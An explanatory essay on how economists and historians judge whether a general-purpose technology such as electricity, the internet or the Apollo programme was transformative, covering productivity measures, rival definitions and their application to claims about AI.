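# How to tell whether a general-purpose technology was transformative: definitions, measurement and past cases

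## Basic terms and the three main cases

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across much of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The usual examples are steam power, electricity and information technology, and some economists hold that a few such technologies drove whole eras of growth. People also call these technologies transformative, meaning that they changed how an economy or a society works. This term is much looser, because people disagree about how much change it requires, what kind and by when.

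The three main cases are electrification, the internet and the Apollo programme, the American project that landed astronauts on the Moon. All three were large, in that each used many resources or had a big direct output. Most economists would call electricity transformative, and the internet too, at least as part of information technology, but few would say the same of Apollo. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, describe electricity and information technology as perhaps the two most important general-purpose technologies to date, and Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, adds steam. Neither list includes the Moon landings, although NASA has described Apollo as, by general agreement, "the supreme technological achievement" of the millennium.

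It is hard to say what rule produces this result, and the historian David Edgerton doubts that there is one. In *The Shock of the Old* (2008), he points out that popular accounts of the twentieth century do include space rockets, alongside nuclear power, computers and the internet. In his view, the technologies on such lists are all famous, and their promoters called them revolutionary from the start. He finds no detailed analysis of their importance behind these lists.

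The same uncertainty now affects claims about artificial intelligence. According to Prospect magazine, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has suggested that AI will be as transformative as electricity or the internet. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that it is one for their analysis but call the question open. Judging these claims requires a few terms from economics.

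### Output, productivity and the alternative

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard measure of the size of an economy. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *What is GDP?* (2020), defines it as the total market value of the goods and services produced within the country in a year. A haircut, for example, counts at the price the customer pays. GDP includes only final products. The agency's glossary entry, *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, explains that statisticians subtract whatever producers use up along the way, so they do not count a baker's flour once as flour and again as bread. Growth figures normally refer to real GDP, which removes the effect of inflation. US real GDP was 2.9 percent higher in 2018 than in 2017. GDP excludes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

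GDP can rise because people work more hours. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, corrects for that. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, illustrates it with imaginary companies that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day with hand tools, and Bob's two workers dig the same distance with an excavator, so Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's.

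But Bob had to pay for the excavator, which costs as much as eight workers. Total factor productivity, or TFP, compares output with all the inputs that statisticians can count, capital as well as labour. Bob and Alice use the same total inputs to dig the same mile of trench, so their TFP is equal. A third company, Carlos's, has two workers and the same kind of excavator as Bob but digs a mile and a half. Carlos's TFP is 50 percent higher than Bob's, perhaps because he schedules the work better or trains his staff, though the accounts don't show the reason.

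For a whole economy, TFP growth is what remains of output growth after statisticians subtract the growth of measured inputs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, in its chapter on the *Office of Productivity and Technology*, relates the two kinds of productivity in this way:

growth in labour productivity ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour worked) + (labour's share of costs × growth in the skills and experience of the workforce)

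Capital deepening is growth in the amount of capital each worker uses. Suppose output per hour and capital per hour both rise by 3 percent in a year, capital accounts for a third of costs, and the workforce is no more skilled than before. Capital deepening then explains 1 percentage point of the growth in output per hour, and total factor productivity (TFP) explains the other 2. Those 2 points include technological progress, but also economies of scale, better management, the movement of resources to more productive firms, and any errors in measuring the inputs.

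The trench companies also show why a big rise in labour productivity can be misleading. Bob's excavator made each of his workers five times as productive, but a mile of trench costs him the same as it costs Alice. If nobody had invented the excavator, he could have hired eight more people and charged the same price. This is a counterfactual, a description of what would have happened without the technology.

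Edgerton argues that a technology's importance to an economy is the difference between using it and using the best alternative. Paper-clips are everywhere, but they matter little because people could staple or pin their papers instead. He applies the same reasoning to a newspaper article whose writer imagined a world without computers and concluded that it would barely function. That is a fair description of what would happen if every computer stopped tonight, but not of a world where nobody had built digital computers, because people would have gone on using and improving punched-card machines, slide rules and analogue computers.

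Many historians dislike counterfactual reasoning because it deals with events that never happened. Edgerton agrees that it is unsatisfactory but argues that it is unavoidable, because anyone who infers a technology's importance from its wide use has tacitly assumed that there was no alternative. Schatzberg (2014), in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, also considers counterfactual reasoning an essential tool for historians of technology, although he questions whether "counterfactual history" is a distinct kind of history. In practice, counterfactuals are hard to check because a world without electricity, for example, would have differed from ours in many ways at once, and they become harder to check the further the imagined history runs.

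A spillover is a benefit that reaches people or firms who did not pay for it. For example, if one factory owner works out a better way to arrange machines around electric motors, a neighboring owner can copy the layout for free. The motor maker's sales do not include the neighbor's gain.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). Jovanovic and Rousseau restate their definition as three features:

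1. The technology spreads to most sectors of the economy.
2. It gets better over time, and so keeps lowering costs for its users.
3. It makes it easier to invent and produce new products or processes.

Kishtainy contrasts a general-purpose technology, which has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy, with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive.

The theory depends mostly on the third feature. As Agrawal and colleagues explain it, an advance in the sector that makes the technology raises the returns to research in the sectors that use it. Firms in those sectors respond with complementary innovations, meaning new products, processes or ways of organising work that make the original technology more useful. These prompt more innovation among the original producers, and the loop repeats. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example was the electric motor, which brought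 manufacturers gains well beyond lower energy costs. Because of this loop, they expected a general-purpose technology to sustain growth for a long time, whereas an ordinary invention would give a single boost.

None of the three features has a natural cut-off. Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge that most technologies have each feature to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree. Even their two main examples differ in how strongly they show each feature. Electricity spread more evenly, reaching the various branches of American manufacturing at much the same time, while information technology spread quickly in some sectors and slowly in others. But information technology improved more, as measured by price. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about 10 times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper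 in the four decades after 1960.

Without a cut-off, scholars have produced lists of very different lengths. According to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, some recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution and others a much wider range. Edgerton adds that the items themselves are hard to define precisely. He asks why economists single out the steam engine rather than the heat engine, a class that includes petrol and diesel engines and turbines. And if "electricity" covers radio, telephones and electronics, it is not clear where electricity stops and information technology begins. Bekar and colleagues accept fuzzy boundaries, noting that economists speak usefully of capital-intensive industries although no exact ratio of capital to output separates them from others. That is a reasonable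 defence of the concept for building theories of growth, but it is less help in deciding whether a particular technology qualifies.

The economic historian Alexander Field has also objected that a technology with many uses is not necessarily more important than one with a single use. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, had one purpose and arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but was only a marginal improvement on earlier pens. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen is not a general-purpose technology because it has many close substitutes, but this relies on a condition they added to the three features above. They agree with Field about the cotton gin, since nothing in the theory rules out a single-purpose technology having some of the same effects as a general-purpose one. Classifying a technology as general-purpose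 therefore does not show that it was transformative.

### The three cases in dates

The public sale of electric power began in 1882. Thomas Edison had developed a practical incandescent lamp in 1879, and in January 1882 he opened a trial central station, a single plant that supplied many customers by wire, under the Holborn Viaduct in London. He opened his first permanent station on 4 September at Pearl Street in New York. It lit about 400 lamps on its first day and about 10,000 within a year (Sulzberger, 2010, *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station*). Edison's low-voltage direct current could not travel far without heavy losses. From the mid-1880s, rival engineers offered alternating current, which transformers could raise to high voltages for long-distance transmission, and it gradually displaced his system.

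Factories took longer to adopt electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that it supplied one percent of the horsepower in the typical American manufacturing industry by about 1894, and they use that date as the start of the electrical era. Manufacturers adopted it fastest between 1899 and 1919, and adoption levelled off around 1929. Thirty-five percent of households had electricity in 1920 and nearly 68 percent had it in 1929, according to Gizmodo's *How the 1920s Thought Electricity Would Transform Farms*. Only about 3 percent of farms had it in 1922, and the federal government did not set up an agency for rural electrification until 1935. The 1940 census, the first to include a question about lighting, found electric light in 78.7 percent of occupied homes, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

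The internet began as ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Department of Defense that connected four computers in late 1969. Over the next two decades, researchers paid by the department extended it and wrote TCP/IP, the common rules that computers on different networks use to exchange data. In 1986 the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, launched a network called NSFNET to link academic researchers to its supercomputers. NSFNET grew from about 2,000 connected computers to more than 2 million by 1993, according to the agency's *Birth of the Commercial Internet*. By then private companies were building their own networks, and the agency switched off its backbone on 30 April 1995. Kende (2015) notes in *Happy Birthday, Backbone* that the world had 16 million internet users that year, and commercial use grew very quickly soon afterwards.

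Apollo has a much clearer chronology. On 25 May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for money to land a man on the Moon and bring him back before the end of the decade. The first crewed flight took place in October 1968 and the first landing on 20 July 1969. The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo* counts six landings and twelve astronauts on the surface. NASA's *The Apollo Program* dates the last mission to December 1972.

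### Four questions behind one word

Someone who calls a technology or a project transformative may have any of four things in mind.

1. How much was spent on it? This is a matter of inputs: money, labour and materials. A very expensive project can still fail.
2. How widely did people use it? Counts of connected homes or electrified factories belong here, and so does the paper-clip, which would score very well.
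3. How much did output or welfare rise because of it? The word "because" brings in the counterfactual. Spectacle is no guide to the answer. Edgerton cites a British doctor of the interwar years who claimed that treating leg ulcers with an elastic plaster, in place of bed rest, could save 1.67 percent of national income a year. Nobody knows whether the saving came about, but if it did, the plaster was one of the most important British technologies of the century.
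4. Did the way the economy works change? Kishtainy's examples are the move of workers into factories under steam power and the reshaping of office administration by computers. A technology could make everyone somewhat richer and leave such arrangements as they were, or it could rearrange working life for decades before average incomes showed much gain.

The questions do not fit the three cases equally well. Apollo was a project with a budget, a goal and an end date, so its cost is fairly easy to establish, but it is not obvious whether "use" of Apollo would mean the flights themselves or the later use of equipment and methods that engineers developed for them. Electricity's users are easy to count, but thousands of firms, cities and households spent money on it over more than a century, so there is no natural way to total the spending.

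Whether a technology counts as transformative also depends on when the question is asked. Steam power is the symbol of the early industrial revolution, but Edgerton points out that it was more important in 1900 than in 1800, both in absolute terms and relative to other sources of power. Someone who measured the effects of steam in 1800, or of electric light in 1890, would have found very little.

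## Rival definitions of a transformative technology

Definitions of a transformative technology differ mainly in their criteria. Some are based on the technology itself, namely how many uses it has and how many other inventions depend on it. Others are based on what happened to the economy afterwards, or on the part the technology played in a longer history. Electricity meets almost all of these criteria, which helps to explain why writers use it so often as an example. Most other candidates meet only some of them.

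### Definitions by technical character

Bekar and colleagues offer the most detailed definition based on the technology itself. In their account, a general-purpose technology has six characteristics:

1. It develops together with the technologies that support it. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for example, and the chips go into better computers.
2. It makes possible many later inventions that are not part of it, and some of these lead to others in turn. Electricity helped to make the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible.
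3. Some of the later inventions typically change how the economy, politics or society works, as social media did.
4. It has no close substitutes. Nothing else can do its job in most of its applications, and they would stop working without it.
5. It has a wide range of applications, either because it has many uses (electricity) or because most of the economy needs its one use (railways).
6. It starts out crude, often with few uses, and becomes more complex.

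Because of the sixth characteristic, a technology usually has no exact date on which it becomes general-purpose. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but people could argue about any year in between. Some candidates never become general-purpose. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential, but as of 2018 engineers had not made them efficient enough for wide use.

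Electricity easily fits the list. When factories put a separate electric motor on each machine, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This, together with tools that could cut hardened steel, helped make Ford's assembly line possible. Ford used the line to mass-produce the family car, which helped create the suburb. The example also shows how broad the third characteristic is. Electricity gets credit for the suburb, but so could steel or the internal combustion engine, and the definition has no rule for dividing the credit.

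The three-masted sailing ship is a harder case. Bekar and colleagues argue that it meets every condition, though some readers had told them it did not belong. Shipbuilders combined three known types of sail and replaced overlapping hull planks with planks that met edge to edge, which helped ships cope with rough seas and sail better against the wind. Navigation and marine insurance improved at the same time. Ocean trade required large, risky investments, which encouraged the growth of joint-stock companies. The centre of European commerce moved from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic coast, and European states colonised the Americas and parts of Africa and Asia. Nothing else could do the ship's work until the iron steamship arrived in the nineteenth century.

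The ship has a distant connection with electricity. Navigators who crossed the Atlantic found that the angle between their compass needles and true north kept changing. This became a serious problem and drew attention to magnetism. In 1600 William Gilbert proposed that the earth was a giant magnet, an early step towards the science behind electric power.

Because a ship has far fewer uses than electricity, Bekar and colleagues give two versions of their definition. The stricter version requires a technology to have many uses across most of the economy. The wider one requires only that most of the economy uses it, so it also includes the printing press, the railway, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane. They prefer the wider version because they want to study how several such technologies compete and combine, and a strict definition would leave at most one in each period.

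Using the wider version, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar counted about 24 general-purpose technologies in history in *Economic Transformations* (2005). *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives 16 examples adapted from that list. The earliest are the domestication of plants, writing and iron, followed by the waterwheel, the three-masted ship and printing. The other ten date from the mid-eighteenth century or later: the factory system, the steam engine, the railway, the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, mass production, lean production, the computer and the internet.

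The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) reviewed the book favourably but could not see a consistent rule behind the list. He noted that it omits the screw, though almost every machine contains screws, and he saw no reason to include the wheel but leave out the ball bearing or the pulley. He also thought the list wrongly combined two kinds of technology. Electric power and microprocessors go into the production of many other goods, whereas a ship or a printing press delivers one final service that many people want. He also doubted that "factory production" was specific enough to count as a technique.

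The 2018 paper excludes the screw because something else could do each of its jobs well enough. The fourth characteristic, the absence of close substitutes, therefore has to exclude many humble but useful things.

### Field's critique and the problem of substitutes

The reply to Alexander Field's comparison of the cotton gin with the felt-tipped pen rests on the same condition, since the pen has many close substitutes. More broadly, Field questioned whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a single class with lessons for other technologies. Bekar and colleagues accept that the three differ in many ways but say that every theory suppresses differences. Economists group firms into monopolies, oligopolies and competitive industries because the grouping helps explain how firms behave in different markets, even though it ignores nearly everything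 that goes on inside a firm. Bekar and colleagues judge the concept of a general-purpose technology in the same way, by whether it helps in building models of growth. That is a fair standard for a theorist, but it gives a historian little reason to expect that a new member of the class will have effects like those of the old ones.

Field also complained that economists were wrong to treat the dynamo, an early type of electrical generator, as the decisive invention. In his view, the steam turbine made commercial electric power possible. Bekar and colleagues reply that no single device was decisive. They define the technology as a growing body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute electricity, which includes dynamos, alternators, transformers and transmission lines. They count the steam turbine as a complementary technology outside it. This definition avoids arguments about which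 machine came first, but it leaves a lot of freedom in deciding which technologies to include.

Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, attack the condition about substitutes directly. They say that almost any technology that people would call general-purpose has substitutes, even if these do some of the jobs less well. Electricity is their example. In the 1930s the gas and electricity industries fought hard over the household market, so households evidently had a choice. Cave and colleagues drop the condition. They ask instead whether a technology:

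- has scope for improvement
- has a wide variety of uses
- works well with existing or potential new technologies
- prompts innovation in other sectors
- makes the other inputs in those sectors, including workers' skills, more productive

Both sides have a point, because whether electricity has a substitute depends on the use and the date. Gas could light a room or heat an oven, but it could not run a radio. Bekar and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which electricity is removed and people turn to the best alternative that exists or could be developed with current knowledge. Semaphore and a fast postal service could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the computer or the electron microscope. They suggest that the number of technologies lost would be a rough measure of how general-purpose electricity has become.

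However, the experiment starts from present-day knowledge, so it has the problem that Edgerton raised about computers. A society that had never had electricity would have spent more than a century improving other things. The experiment therefore measures how much people now depend on electricity, which may be much more than they gained by adopting it.

Keeping or dropping the condition also affects verdicts on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) concluded that it was premature to call AI a general-purpose technology, partly because older software or human workers could do most of what AI then did, so few systems would have collapsed without it. Another reason was that AI, despite its many uses, was not widely used. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, fewer than 3 percent of firms were using or testing any one type of AI.

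Four years later, Baily and colleagues found a compelling case that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is a general-purpose technology, although they thought the evidence of widespread adoption was weaker than the rest. They asked whether it was spreading, improving and prompting further innovation but, unlike the earlier paper, did not ask about substitutes. The technology had also changed a great deal between the two papers.

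### Definitions by aggregate effect

In the published version of their chapter, Jovanovic and Rousseau add a different kind of condition, that a general-purpose technology must be "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". "Aggregate" means visible in the economy as a whole, for instance in national output or productivity. A technology that spreads everywhere and leads to countless inventions does not meet this definition if such measures hardly change.

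This is closer to what most people mean by transformative, but it requires deciding when to look for the effect. Jovanovic and Rousseau date each era by adoption. They start both the electrical era and the information technology era when the technology reached a one percent share, which for information technology was in 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor. They end the electrical era at about 1930, when adoption levelled off. Bekar and colleagues call that end date arbitrary, since many later inventions also depended on electricity. When adoption levels off, firms have finished installing a technology, but they may keep finding new uses for it for decades.

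Bekar and colleagues also make the more basic objection that economic effects do not belong in the definition. If economists call a technology general-purpose only once it has had a large aggregate effect, then such technologies have large effects by definition, and nobody can ask whether the effects follow from the technical characteristics, or under what conditions.

They point to a similar mistake in older growth models, which defined technology so that any change in it had to show up immediately in output and productivity. In the late 1980s, information technology was changing quickly while measured productivity growth hardly moved. Economists could not use the models to study this puzzle because the models ruled it out.

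Lasers are Bekar and colleagues' main example of a technology that an effect-based definition would miss. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, and many developments could not have happened without them. Yet lasers did not disrupt the wider economy the way most new general-purpose technologies have. Bekar and colleagues think this is because lasers fitted into the existing structure. For example, a shop could install a laser scanner without rebuilding the shop or reorganising the firm.

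This explanation seems to conflict with the third characteristic on Bekar and colleagues' own list, that a general-purpose technology leads to others that change the economic structure, and often politics and society as well. If lasers needed no major structural change, it is not obvious how they meet this criterion. Bekar and colleagues do not check lasers against the six characteristics as they do electricity and the ship. Their definition leaves out growth and productivity figures but still includes a weaker idea of transformation.

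They also argue that a technology can matter greatly to growth without causing a visible surge. If technology stood still, each additional machine would add less to output than the one before, and growth from investment alone would eventually fade out. New technology raises what an additional machine can produce, but heavy investment at the same time lowers it, so the return on new machines may stay level or even fall while technology is improving fast. In that case, the technology still contributes to growth by preventing a slowdown.

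In computer simulations of Carlaw and Lipsey's growth model, the arrival of a new general-purpose technology had no consistent connection with faster or slower growth. Several such technologies were usually at different stages, and more often than not their effects cancelled out in the totals. If the model is right, a technology could fail Jovanovic and Rousseau's test because of the effects of other technologies at the time.

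A list of technical characteristics does not show whether electricity made people richer. A definition that leaves out economic effects lets researchers ask that question, but they have to measure the effects to answer it. Weak growth figures also cannot disqualify a technology under such a definition, which makes it harder to say what evidence would.

### One-off gains and lasting growth

Baily and colleagues distinguish three forms an aggregate effect can take and name an invention for each: the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope.

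The light bulb made workers more productive because they could see better and had fewer accidents. Productivity grew faster than usual while workplaces were installing electric light. Once every workplace had it, there was no further direct gain. Economists call this a level effect, because output per hour stayed higher than it would otherwise have been but its growth rate went back to normal.

The dynamo represents general-purpose technologies. Replacing belts and shafts with wires and motors saved energy in all but the simplest factories, which was a level effect like the light bulb's. Firms then gained more by working out better factory layouts. The technology also kept improving, so more firms adopted it and new uses became worthwhile. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, which keep growth higher for as long as new applications keep coming.

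The microscope represents inventions that make research more efficient. Economists call them "inventions of methods of invention", a term that Baily and colleagues trace to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925. Other examples are the telescope, the DNA sequencer, the corporate research laboratory and the hybridisation process that breeders developed to create new varieties of corn. Because these inventions lower the cost of later discoveries, Baily and colleagues expect them to raise the growth rate for a sustained period.

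Suppose that output per hour normally grows by 1.5 percent a year, and that a new technology raises this to 2 percent. If the technology is like the light bulb, and growth returns to 1.5 percent once it has spread after ten years, output per hour stays about 5 percent higher than it would have been. If the technology is like the microscope, and growth remains at 2 percent, output per hour is about 28 percent higher after fifty years and 63 percent higher after a hundred.

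During the first ten years, though, the two paths are identical, so early productivity figures cannot show which kind of technology has arrived. Baily and colleagues therefore look at the characteristics of generative AI and conclude that it resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. They treat this as an encouraging sign but do not forecast how much growth will follow, because that depends on how quickly firms can put the technology to use.

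Inventions don't always fit into one category. As Baily and colleagues acknowledge, demand for electric light led companies to build central power stations, which could then supply motors as well. Classifying the light bulb by its direct effect alone would miss its largest consequence.

### Definitions by historical role

Historians have often been more interested in where a technology came from and what arrived alongside it. Mokyr calls the product of a rare flash of insight a macroinvention. In his account, people for much of history made small improvements as a by-product of ordinary work and only occasionally produced a macroinvention, such as the water mill or the printing press.

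Mokyr defines macroinventions by their novelty, so his definition selects a different set of technologies. According to Bekar and colleagues, it includes spectacles, the weight-driven clock, the bicycle and the hot-air balloon. The balloon was unlike anything before it, but it did not change how most people worked or lived. Bekar and colleagues find the class too broad for their purposes.

In his review, Mokyr credits Lipsey and his co-authors with distinguishing inventions that use radically new principles from those that put familiar principles to a radically new use. X-rays and smallpox vaccination had no obvious precursors. The printing press used a familiar principle, since mints had long stamped designs onto coins, but the result was unlike anything earlier techniques could produce. An invention can therefore have a very large effect without being especially original engineering.

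Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez took a larger unit. Their techno-economic paradigm is a whole constellation of key technologies together with the structures that support them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, set out a sequence of five technological revolutions that draws on Perez and other writers:

| Period | Main change | General-purpose technologies |
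|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | Large-scale use of coal in place of water power | Steam power |
| 1825–1850 | Steam power in textiles and railways | Factories, railways |
| 1860–1900 | Steel, mechanised manufacturing, lighting, telephones, motors | Electricity, internal combustion engine |
| 1930–1950 | Synthetic materials and electronics | Mass production |
| From 1980 | Convergence of computers and telecommunications | Computer, internet |

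Thinking in constellations is realistic, because technologies arrive in groups and depend on one another, but it makes any single technology hard to assess. Electricity shares its period with steel, telephones and the internal combustion engine, and the scheme does not show how much of the change would have happened without electricity. Bekar and colleagues make the related complaint that the concept is useful for writing history but includes far too much to be the basis of a growth model.

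### Definitions of transformative AI

"Transformative AI" originally had a much stricter definition than any of these. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose those two events because he thought they had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He also gave a more detailed definition with some numerical thresholds, but acknowledged that it still left plenty of room for judgement.

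The definition concerns an AI's effects on the world, so a system could qualify without consciousness, emotions or many ordinary human abilities. Karnofsky's examples include AI that greatly speeds up a few important areas of science while remaining limited in others. His term therefore differs from "artificial general intelligence", which usually refers to a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can.

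In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who came across Karnofsky's definition took it to mean something much smaller. He suspected that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was partly to blame, since people who use that phrase usually mean a far more modest change. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, which writers usually associate with electricity and computers. By Karnofsky's standard, then, AI could have as much impact as electricity and still not be transformative.

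Others were already using the term more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected several definitions, including Allan Dafoe's "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which does not specify how large a change must be to count as radical. Michael Horowitz's definition covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. It is based on what a system can do, so a system could meet it in a laboratory without changing anything outside. In 2018, consultants and government offices were saying that AI was already transforming business and daily life.

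Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that what all the accepted historical cases have in common is practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. This can happen when people build a technology into everything they rely on. Trying to eliminate electricity now, for example, would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. It can also happen when a technology permanently changes incentives, as nuclear weapons did for conflict between great powers.

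They then sort irreversible changes by how many areas of life they affect and how extreme they are, which gives three levels:

- **Narrowly transformative:** an irreversible change mainly in one area, such as warfare or education. Their historical example is nuclear weapons.
- **Transformative:** an irreversible change in most important aspects of life. A rise in productivity across the economy is a key sign of it. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are the examples.
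- **Radically transformative:** a change extreme enough to alter the long-run measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

The scheme can include nuclear weapons, which few people would deny changed the world but which definitions based on breadth of use leave out. It also makes disagreements easier to spot, since two people who both call AI transformative may mean different levels.

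Irreversibility alone does not make a technology transformative, however. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which has kept its layout since the nineteenth century because so many people and machines depend on it. The layout is very hard to reverse, but hardly anyone would call it transformative. Electricity differs from it in the size and breadth of the change, but they give no cut-offs for either.

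No single past technology clearly belongs at the top level, which is another difficulty with it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no agreement that steam, the obvious candidate, brought about the industrial revolution alone, and Lipsey and his co-authors considered steam a relatively minor factor before 1830. The agricultural and industrial revolutions both seem to have come from clusters of technologies along with social changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI may also be more like a cluster than a single technology, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robotics. If so, comparing AI as a whole with electricity alone already favours AI.

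### Six cases under four definitions

The table below applies four of these definitions to six cases. Verdicts marked "inferred" follow from the wording of the definition, but no author states them. The others come from the works discussed above, though not always from the one that supplied the definition. For example, Bekar and colleagues say that lasers had no protracted aggregate impact, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank electricity below the industrial revolution.

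None of these authors classifies Apollo. It was a project that used many technologies, so the six characteristics do not really apply to it. The landings also stopped in 1972, which is hard to reconcile with irreversible change, although some techniques from the programme may have had lasting effects in a narrow field. It is unclear how much irreversible change lasers caused, because they are widely used but produced no obvious economy-wide rise in productivity. The ship probably had an aggregate impact, since Bekar and colleagues regard the trade it carried as the main source of growth in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

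| Case | Six characteristics (Bekar and colleagues) | Protracted aggregate impact (Jovanovic and Rousseau) | Level of irreversible change (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Comparable to the industrial revolution (Karnofsky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Transformative | No |
| Internet | Yes | Yes, as part of information technology (inferred) | Transformative (inferred) | No (inferred) |
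| Apollo programme | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | None, or narrow at most (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No (inferred) | Narrowly transformative | No (inferred) |
| Lasers | Yes | No | Unclear (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Three-masted ship | Yes, in the wider version | Probably (inferred) | Probably transformative (inferred) | No (inferred) |

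## Why a loose criterion makes the claim uninformative

In 2020 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called AI "more profound than fire or electricity" (quoted in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone). Nobody could check this strong-sounding claim without knowing what would count as more profound than electricity.

A label is informative to the extent that it rules things out. Calling an animal a mammal rules out birds, fish and insects, but calling it a living thing rules out nothing, because every animal is one.

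Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, measures this in bits. One bit cuts the remaining possibilities in half. If someone picks an invention at random from a list and reveals only that it meets a certain criterion, the information gained is:

bits = log₂(inventions on the list ÷ inventions that meet the criterion)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the list contains 1,000 notable inventions.

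| Inventions that meet the criterion | Information in "this one meets it" |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 bit |
| 24 | about 5.4 bits |
| 3 | about 8.4 bits |

The list is imaginary, but Lipsey and his co-authors did count about 24 general-purpose technologies. The shortest lists contain only steam, electricity and information technology, so two economists could use the same term while one rules out far more than the other.

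In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the historians David and Wright (1999) worried that the concept of a general-purpose technology "may be getting out of hand." They had looked at an early version of Lipsey's list, which included lasers and the factory system, and at a proposal to add chemical engineering. They doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions and suggested that some items were parts of deeper breakthroughs.

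*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the lack of an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence benefits investors and companies because it keeps their promises open-ended. But people often loosen a criterion without meaning to.

### How a criterion becomes loose

One way to loosen the criterion is to count potential as an effect. In November 2017 Mark Taylor, research director at the manufacturer Dyson, told a House of Lords committee that AI had "the possibility of being a fourth industrial revolution", according to the UK Parliament transcript. No later event could contradict this, since a possibility that never comes about was still a possibility. A month later Edgerton told the same committee that such talk was "just reheated rhetoric from years ago". Computer Weekly's *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee* reports that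 he quoted at length from Harold Wilson's 1963 "white heat" speech about technological revolution, given the year before Wilson became prime minister.

Early promise is an unreliable guide to how important a technology will become. Oxford University Press Canada's description of *The Shock of the Old* lists the V-2 rocket and Concorde among much-praised technologies that were costly failures, while corrugated iron became hugely important in poor countries because it was cheap, light and durable. Bekar and colleagues say that biotechnology and nanotechnology clearly had the potential to become general-purpose from early on, whereas computers and the internet took people by surprise. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a dramatic increase in the scope of AI but says that the effect on labour productivity remains uncertain.

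Leaving out a deadline has a similar result, because defenders of the claim can answer any disappointing figure with "not yet". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks technological progress is exponential, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks it follows an S-curve that eventually flattens. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. Unless they name a date, data from the rising part of the curve cannot show who is right.

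Forecasts with dates or numbers can at least turn out to be wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, working from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population. Adoption in the United States is now about 92 percent and still rising, though Modis warned that his figure was only notional.

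A deadline does little to make a claim testable if it keeps moving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a median answer of 2047 in a 2023 expert survey. That was 13 years earlier than the median a year before, but still about two decades away, as such forecasts have typically been. Current forecasts may still be right, but a forecaster who has moved the date several times should say what would count as a miss. The economist Daron Acemoglu was stricter, limiting his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. A longer limit can also be reasonable, since electricity took decades to change factories.

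The starting date matters too. Edgerton, in *Creole technologies and global histories*, complains that historians confuse a technology's invention with its use and so discuss it mainly when it was new. If they dated horsepower by when it was used most, much of its peak period would fall in the twentieth century. The number of horses on American farms peaked in 1915, at more than 21 million, and the German army had 1.2 million horses at the beginning of 1945.

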